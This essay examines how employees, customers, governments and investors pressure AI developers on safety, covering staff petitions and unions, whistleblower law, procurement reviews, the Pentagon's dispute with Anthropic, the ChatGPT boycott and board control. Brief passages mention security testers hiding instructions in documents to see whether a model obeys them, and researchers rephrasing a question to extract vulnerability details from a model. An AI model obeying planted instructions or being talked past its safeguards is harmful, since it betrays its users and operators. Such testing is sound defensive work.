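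In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signers argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which would work "if none of us know where the others stand". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* gives an early count of more than 160 signers at Google and 40 at OpenAI. The letter showed staff at each company that people at the other agreed with them, but the signers didn't say what they would do if their employers refused. Both companies later made deals with the Pentagon. In April, over 600 Google employees also petitioned the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without success.

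In May, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In a vote limited to CWU members at DeepMind, 98% had been in favour. The employees want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Computer Weekly reports that staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve core products such as Gemini. This could hurt Google where it competes hardest, though managers might struggle to distinguish a research strike from ordinary research failures.

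Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 1 December Steinhorn reported that a ballot of about 1,200 staff was still to come. Winning it may give the unions only limited influence, because Google argues that a union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. The legal route can also be slow and uncertain. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected the application more than a year later.

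The campaign may already have helped to win a smaller concession over a clause in DeepMind's contracts that bans staff for life from disparaging the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a discussion group in which dozens of employees debated the clause, some comparing it to Orwell's *1984*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, openly broke the clause. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving.

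| Campaign | Demand | Share of staff | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Drop a Pentagon contract | A few per cent of Google | Some resignations | Google dropped it and made a weapons pledge, removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Over 90% | Mass move to Microsoft | Altman returned within five days |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Let leavers criticise the company | Very small | Bad publicity | OpenAI stopped enforcing them |
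| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 0.1% of Alphabet and 0.4% of OpenAI, early count | None stated | Both companies made deals |
| DeepMind union, from spring 2026 | End military uses, add ethical controls | Ballot of 1,200 pending | Research strikes under discussion | Unresolved |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to make a slowdown possible | 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI, 1.9% of Google's AI staff | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

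Small groups won when the employer had little to give up, such as a minor contract or a clause that had become embarrassing, so the number of people involved doesn't by itself explain the results. The one demand for a major concession that succeeded had the support of almost the whole company. These campaigns show that staff can win concessions from a reluctant employer. But none asked a developer to delay a model or test it for longer, so they don't show that staff can make one adopt a demanding safety practice. Quiet pressure inside a company may have achieved more, but outsiders rarely hear about it.

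### A petition that employers could sign

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) comes closest to a demand about catastrophic risk. Its signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". More than 1,200 employees signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

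Employees can't be putting much pressure on a chief executive who signs the same petition. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement makes no demands of any company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They want the option to pause later, with a third party checking that everyone complies.

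Turning to government makes sense if the signers are right that no company can realistically slow down alone, but some useful steps are possible before the US government acts. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily.

The percentages in the table come from a count that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They are shares of all staff, based on LinkedIn's totals, so the share among researchers could well be higher. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people. Even so, roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign a statement that their chief executive supported. thezvi also notes that xAI, which has the weakest reputation for safety among the large American developers, was conspicuously missing.

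### The conditional pledge

A conditional pledge, which is still only a proposal, would let worried researchers jointly threaten to stop making models more capable. Each would promise to stop for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory promised the same. They might take leave, walk out, or do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories. The proposal draws on an agreement among synthetic biologists to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, although they had far less money at stake than AI researchers do.

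To illustrate the threshold's effect, suppose a researcher would give up $1 million to see the race slow down, but would be fired and lose $2 million in shares for stopping work alone. In a three-month stoppage by a third of the company's researchers, the same researcher would lose only $100,000 in pay, because the company can hardly fire so many.

- Stopping alone costs $2 million and changes almost nothing.
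- Signing a pledge that falls short of its threshold costs nothing, provided the employer never learns who signed.
- Signing a pledge that reaches its threshold costs $100,000 and brings a slowdown that the researcher values at $1 million.

The threshold removes the fear of being the only one to act. Because it applies to every laboratory, it also removes the fear of helping a less careful competitor. What remains is the temptation to let others do it. If enough colleagues will sign anyway, the researcher can refuse, keep the $100,000 and still get the slowdown. For someone who weighs only these costs and benefits, signing is worthwhile when

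q × B > t × L

where q is the chance that this one signature decides whether the pledge reaches its threshold, B is the value of the slowdown to the researcher, t is the chance that the pledge reaches its threshold with the signature included, and L is the pay lost in a stoppage. If t is 30%, the expected cost is $30,000, so q has to exceed 3%. With hundreds of signers it will probably be lower. But a researcher who thinks the stoppage might prevent human extinction will put B far above $1 million, and many people will do their share simply because they think it's right.

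Signing a pledge to stop work is also easier than keeping it. Courts are unlikely to enforce the pledge, and when it takes effect, each signer may wait to see whether the others walk out. The organisers also have to check that signers are employees without exposing them, which is difficult because the obvious proof is a work email address that the employer controls. A trusted third party could hold the names until enough people have signed. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, similarly alerts a lawyer only once enough people have named the same person.

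If every laboratory must take part, the staff of any one of them can block the effort by not signing. Researchers at Alibaba or DeepSeek would risk their jobs and attention from their government, and may never sign in large numbers. Leaving the Chinese laboratories out would make the threshold easier to reach, but American researchers would again fear giving them the lead. xAI poses the same problem inside the United States. Employees of lagging developers are probably the least likely to sign, although their signatures matter most for restraining those developers.

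American strike law was also designed for other kinds of dispute. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, which probably don't include how fast to develop AI. The law doesn't protect supervisors, and under a 1938 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, a company can permanently replace workers who strike for economic reasons. Supporters of unions reply that many team leaders don't count as supervisors. They add that a union contract could limit dismissals, let shares keep vesting through a strike and set up a strike fund, though researchers would have to win that contract first.

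### What holds researchers back

Employees who quit lose their unvested shares, and managers know exactly how much each person would lose, which makes a threat to quit less believable. A temporary stoppage costs employees less, as long as the company doesn't dismiss them for it. Researchers on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers to a sponsoring employer, have about 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. Some nonprofits can sponsor these visas outside the annual limit and could hire these researchers, but they would need real work for perhaps dozens of new employees at once.

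Confidentiality agreements also make collective action harder, because employees who can't describe what worries them will struggle to persuade colleagues in other teams, let alone at other companies. Customers and politicians give less support to employees who can't explain in public why they are threatening to act.

AI may soon weaken researchers' bargaining position. Axios reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A stoppage by 40% of a laboratory's researchers might cut output by about 40% if people do all the research, but by only about 20% if AI agents do half of it without help. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that this is a reason to unionise now. Liguori thinks they still have plenty of leverage because systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance. For a while, automation could strengthen the position of the few people who direct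 the agents and decide how to use the chips, but they are often senior staff with the most valuable shares.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who can't organise colleagues may still be able to warn the authorities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for such warnings or using contracts to prevent them. According to the text published by FindLaw, these employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the state's AI transparency law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) shows that the second condition is strict, since the risk must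 involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says they must give monthly updates to whoever made the report. Directors and officers receive quarterly summaries, so they can't easily claim they weren't informed.

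The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, even though outside testers are often contractors. The protection also doesn't cover someone who goes to the press, which is how former employees forced OpenAI to change its exit agreements.

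Several proposals in Congress would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law forbids it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a similar text, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and told the government. The Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions, and Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces a separate bill for people who expose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's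 jurisdiction.

Even under a good law, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove otherwise. Still, whistleblower protection has an advantage over any kind of joint action because it needs only one willing person. At a lagging developer where few employees would sign a pledge, a single engineer could still give a regulator the evidence it needs, if the regulator has the power to act.

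## What business, government and individual customers demand

A company that objects to how an AI developer behaves risks much less than an employee who does, because it has no unvested shares to lose and can often move its work to a rival's model. But customers know less than employees about what happens inside a developer, and most buy AI to get a job done. How much they add to S, the sales term in the adoption condition, depends on what they ask before they sign and what they can check afterwards.

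### A procurement review, step by step

Large organisations put software suppliers through a review that can take months and involves lawyers and security staff as well as the people who want the product. For example, a hospital group might review an AI developer this way before using its model to summarise patients' notes.

1. **Security questionnaire.** The developer answers a long list of questions about how it encrypts data, which of its staff can read it and how soon it reports a breach. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard set of 261. Developers often add a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes how well their security controls worked over several months. This step touches catastrophic risk in one place, because controls that keep intruders away from patients' notes may also keep thieves away from model weights. But the hospital is asking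 about its own data, and a developer could guard that well and its weights badly.

2. **Certification.** The hospital may ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. To get one, a company has to adopt an AI policy, put named people in charge, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, and show an outside auditor that it follows its own procedures. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The auditor examines how the company is run and doesn't certify that any particular model is safe, though some newer certificates, backed by insurers, include tests of the product. Catastrophic risk comes in only if the developer puts it in its own risk assessment, and even then the standard sets no level of danger at which the developer must stop.

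3. **Data terms.** The hospital's lawyers want a promise that the developer won't train on patients' notes, and a limit on how long it keeps them. Some customers insist that it keep nothing. This touches catastrophic risk in the wrong direction, since, as Karnofsky pointed out, a developer without records may never learn that its model caused a disaster.

4. **Indemnity and liability.** The two sides settle who pays if something goes wrong. Under a cap like the one in OpenAI's standard business terms, a hospital that pays $2 million a year could recover about $2 million for most kinds of loss. Strangers whom the model might hurt have no part in this negotiation, so it leaves catastrophic risk alone.

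5. **Model tests.** The hospital runs several models on, say, 500 old notes, and its doctors count the facts each one invents or leaves out. Its security staff may hide instructions in a document to see whether the model obeys them. They may also check that an agent stays within its permissions. These last two tests do overlap with catastrophic risk, because a model that exceeds its authority in a hospital may do so elsewhere. But nobody at the hospital checks whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and a model that could would summarise notes just as well.

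The US military vets its AI suppliers more closely. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. Each time Anthropic supplies a new Claude model, cloud companies and the department run their own security tests and evaluations before anyone uses it in operations. They test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Vetting this thorough probably makes a developer harder to steal from, which reduces catastrophic risk. But the evaluations mainly establish whether the model does the military's work properly.

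### Why firms choose one model over another

Investors in AI developers ran the best-known surveys of business buyers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a large stake in Anthropic, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they moved to a different model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities.

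Safety's apparent lead is within the margin of error, which is about four percentage points for a sample of 600, so the four reasons are practically tied. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer. Managers worried about leaked customer records would have chosen it, as would those worried about bioweapons, and the first group is surely far larger.

Menlo's mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders found that only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already had. Customers had alternatives, though. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. A firm with five models can easily give a developer less work, and firms commonly do so to get better results or lower bills. Holmes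 reports in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that some companies had begun looking for the cheapest chatbot for their workers.

As with researchers' pay, measuring how much buyers value safety itself would require a survey that made them weigh it against price. Until someone runs one, there is little evidence that firms pay for protection against catastrophes except what developers say they hear from customers.

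### How copyright indemnities spread in 2023

Business buyers quickly obtained one protection from almost the whole industry, against copyright claims. By early 2023 artists, programmers and the picture agency Getty Images had sued AI companies for training on their work without permission. A firm that used AI to write its advertisements could see that it might be sued too, since it would be publishing whatever the model had copied.

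In June 2023, Adobe promised to cover business customers' legal costs and damages if they were sued over the output of its image generator. Microsoft made a similar commitment for its Copilot assistants in September, explaining that customers were asking whether they could use them without worrying about copyright claims. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Anthropic made its promise less than four months after Microsoft, whereas Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework.

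Indemnities spread quickly mainly because the loss would otherwise have fallen on the buyer. A company's lawyers could refuse to approve a product without one, and once Microsoft offered an indemnity, every rival's sales staff had to explain why they didn't. The promise was also easy to check, because a lawyer could read the clause in an afternoon and compare it with a competitor's without knowing anything about neural networks.

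The indemnity also cost the developers little. If one customer in 10,000 is sued each year and each lawsuit costs $2 million, the developer pays an average of $200 per customer per year, which is very little on a large contract. In the adoption condition, C was small, D was zero because no launch had to wait, and S included every sale that would otherwise have stalled in the legal department.

Because they had promised to indemnify customers, the developers had more reason to stop their models from reproducing protected work. Microsoft also required customers to leave its content filters on. But the indemnity protected buyers and did nothing directly for artists and writers. Authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries had to sue, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion.

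Very few safety practices resemble a copyright indemnity, which protects the customer directly and is easy to verify. A promise to test thoroughly whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mainly protects people other than the customer, takes expertise to verify and may delay a launch.

### The Pentagon rejects two limits on Claude

In 2026 the US government punished a developer for limits meant to protect other people. Protecting the public is a government's job, so one would expect it to care about strangers more than other customers do.

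In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms already allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

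On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and others from Anthropic. Anthropic's head of policy said, and the government didn't dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

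Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began to drop Claude.

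Under the law that Hegseth cited, a "supply chain risk" is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Regulators had in mind foreign spies and terrorists. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Emil Michael, the official in charge of the negotiations, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

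OpenAI had meanwhile made a deal. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Sam Altman called Michael on 25 February and that they had a rough framework within a day. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, Altman told staff on 26 February that OpenAI had the same two red lines but wanted to enforce some of them through its technology. It would keep its models in the cloud and have researchers with security clearances monitor how the military used them. OpenAI argued that keeping the models in the cloud ruled out autonomous weapons because they need a model on board. Anthropic had considered the same solution and thought it inadequate, presumably because a model in a distant data centre can still make decisions for a weapon.

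Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", and Google later made its own agreement, although staff at Google and OpenAI had written a letter asking both companies to hold out. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The department had told officers who used Claude in March to remove it within 180 days, so the move wasn't their free choice.

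### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. It weighed military needs during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

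On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the supply chain law. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to permit the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply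 chain risk* (2026) reports.

Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but other agencies can use Claude, and military contractors can do other business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

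### The Pentagon's case

The government's best argument is that an unelected company like Anthropic shouldn't decide what the military may do. Congress and the courts already limit the military, and voters can remove the president who commands it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer says that a company can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Defence officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use, but they objected to a company telling them what they could do.

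Officers also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called it in real time, which would be a poor arrangement in a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

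The argument about authority seems to justify the Pentagon buying elsewhere. Anthropic accepted that, and Amodei offered several times to help move the military to another supplier. But the argument is a much weaker reason for calling the company a potential saboteur. Lin found that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the government conceded that Claude is no more dangerous than any other "black box" model.

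The two sides also disagreed about what to do when the law has gaps. If officials use AI to combine legally obtained records into a detailed profile of every citizen, that surveillance may be lawful only because Congress never imagined it. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that Congress should change the law. That is the proper remedy, but it could take years, and until then a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to such surveillance.

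In June the same government objected that Anthropic's products weren't safe enough. Roytburg reports that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic took both models offline, though it called the problem minor. The regulator's order worked immediately, whereas a customer with the same worry could only have stopped using the models itself.

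### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News. The company had a reason to quote a high figure, since it was trying to persuade judges that it had suffered serious harm. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Most of the possible loss came from the threat to contractors, many of them large companies that buy AI for purposes unrelated to defence. Hegseth went further than an ordinary dissatisfied customer by trying to make other customers stop buying too, but Lin blocked that part.

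But more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban, Anthropic told Fortune (2026). If one in 20 of those seven million people paid $20 a month for a year, they would bring in $84 million, close to the annual value of the lost agreement. To replace $2 billion a year, Anthropic would need more than eight million extra subscribers at that price.

The gains lasted, although the dispute did not cause all of them. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The number paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, and kept growing after the jump in March. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also attributes the growth to new products and viral marketing, and dates the steepest rise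 to late January and February, mostly before the ban. Rijo's *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (2026) reports that the share of new users still active on Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%.

These figures don't show whether Anthropic came out ahead. Even if it did, other developers would be unwise to expect the same. The US president had attacked Anthropic by name over two easily understood issues, and a developer that spends an extra month testing for biological misuse won't get that kind of publicity.

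### Measuring the boycott of ChatGPT

While Claude was gaining users, a campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to leave ChatGPT. It had started before OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and for other reasons. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* lists political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. Organisers claimed 17,000 pledges before the agreement and more than 2.5 million supporters after it, but according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the later figure included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott.

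Data on what people did with their phones are more useful. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates for the first days from Sensor Tower, an app analytics company. Futurism reports the company's later figures, and *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cites OpenAI's internal data.

| Measure | First days | Later | Source |
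|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Up 295% in the US on 28 February from the day before | Up 413% in March and 132% in April from a year earlier | Lee; Futurism |
| ChatGPT daily users in the US | Down 13% on 28 February from the day before, but by 1 March down only 2% from a week earlier | No comparable figure | Lee |
| ChatGPT weekly users worldwide | More than 900 million | Close to 1 billion in late July | FOX 4; Hess |
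| Claude downloads in the US | Up 51% on 28 February from the day before; ahead of ChatGPT on 2 March | No comparable figure | Lee |

The widely reported 295% increase in uninstalls started from a low base, because few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day. Lee reports that uninstalls over the first four days averaged three times their earlier level. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes ChatGPT each day, that means two more per 1,000 each day, or an extra 0.8% of users over the four days. The later increases are harder to interpret because ChatGPT had more users who could uninstall it than a year earlier. Still, the April figure was much lower than March's, which suggests that the protest was fading.

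Uninstalling an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and even a count of cancellations would be hard to interpret. According to Futurism, OpenAI expected the number of people on its $20 plan to fall by about 80% in 2026, to nine million, as it introduced a cheaper plan.

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market was also falling before anyone organised a boycott, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Over the same period, Grok's share rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok belongs to xAI, a lagging developer, so people who left ChatGPT weren't generally looking for a more careful one.

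The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calls the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". That is probably right, but the cost of a single safety practice is also small relative to the whole business. Futurism's figures imply that about 45 million people were on the $20 plan. If 2% of them cancelled for a year, OpenAI would lose $216 million in revenue. In the earlier example, a month of extra testing cost a developer with a close rival $170 million. A boycott far too small to threaten a developer's survival could therefore make testing worthwhile, if customers were boycotting over the lack of testing and would come back once it was done.

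The boycotters did get a concession. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract so that the military wouldn't use its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Customers deserve only part of the credit, because Altman's employees had been asking for the same limit and he had endorsed it before the deal. The concession was also easy to make, since it required new wording but didn't delay any product.

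### Which buyers reward which kind of safety

Businesses favor developers that offer reliability, data security and protection from lawsuits, because they are harmed when these are missing and can check for at least some of them before buying. A lagging developer that wants hospitals and banks as customers has to improve on them, but it can do so without spending anything on reducing dangers to third parties.

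Some consumers will reward a developer for taking a public stand on a moral question they already care about. They act fast, but they respond to what reaches the news, and many soon return to their usual chatbot out of habit. QuitGPT targeted the best-known chatbot, although xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms first. A less famous developer with worse practices may feel little pressure from these consumers.

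The Pentagon rewards security and dependable performance, but it treated limits on use as a defect, so keeping its two limits made S negative for Anthropic with this customer. The dispute also shows that a large buyer can change what developers agree to with one contract clause. Within about seven weeks of Hegseth's January order, xAI and OpenAI had both agreed to supply the military on terms close to his. An administration could likewise require outside testing before release, or stronger protection for model weights, in every federal AI contract. Developers that wanted the business, including lagging ones, would then have a commercial reason to comply.

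## What investors and boards demand

AI developers need investors' money. By early November 2026, for example, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But the founders of most leading developers have kept control of their companies, and investors have mostly accepted this. A large shareholder therefore can't count on having as much influence as a government that can put a safety clause in every contract it signs.

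### The investors' options

An investor who distrusts a developer can refuse to buy its shares. As with researchers, this hurts the developer only if too few others will take the investor's place. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled such boycotts in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. In their model, the effect on a company's cost of capital depends on how much capital the boycotters have, how much of the market they shun and how closely the shunned shares move with the rest. With realistic figures, the effect was too small to change what companies do.

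Investors can also buy the shares at a lower price, which reduces K in the adoption condition. Even a small discount could matter. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If worries about safety had lowered the price by 1%, the same shares would have raised about $800 million less, almost five times the $170 million that a month of testing cost in the earlier example.

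Shareholders can vote on directors and on proposals from other shareholders. Big private investors sometimes negotiate a seat on the board. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its important risks, and investors, journalists and regulators can check those disclosures.

A large investor may have other kinds of leverage. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In June, Amazon researchers reportedly told the White House about the flaw they had found in Fable, and the government's order followed. Roytburg notes that analysts disagree about Amazon's motive, since it also sells rival models. A competitor can also hurt Anthropic faster than most of its shareholders can, by withdrawing computing power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data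 company PitchBook, reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice and that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion.

### Who controls the developers

| Developer | Who has control | What other shareholders have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the company's directors | Most of the equity, but no power to choose the board |
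| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 51% of Alphabet's votes | A minority of votes, or shares with none |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | A minority of votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | Shares in SpaceX as a whole |

Founders often defend this kind of control as protection against short-sighted investors, but it protects them whether or not they want to spend money on safety. At Meta and xAI, the two developers on this list with the weakest safety records, outside shareholders can't outvote the person in charge.

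OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This status can protect a company from a takeover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, even though the purpose is supposed to benefit the public. A company can also give up the status easily, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

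OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. When it reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A committee of its foundation can stop a release. However, the foundation received about 26% of the company's equity, so it becomes richer when OpenAI grows, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Staff can also defeat a board that has the legal right to act, as they did in November 2023.

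### How Anthropic's board works

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic's structure as "novel". Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a single share that earns no profit but lets it elect and remove directors. A company owned by the co-founders holds another single share, which also earns no profit but carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

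The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it sounds. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Employees will also have a say over this seat. If the trust wants to delay a model and the founders don't, it can count on three votes at most, even if it replaces its own three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

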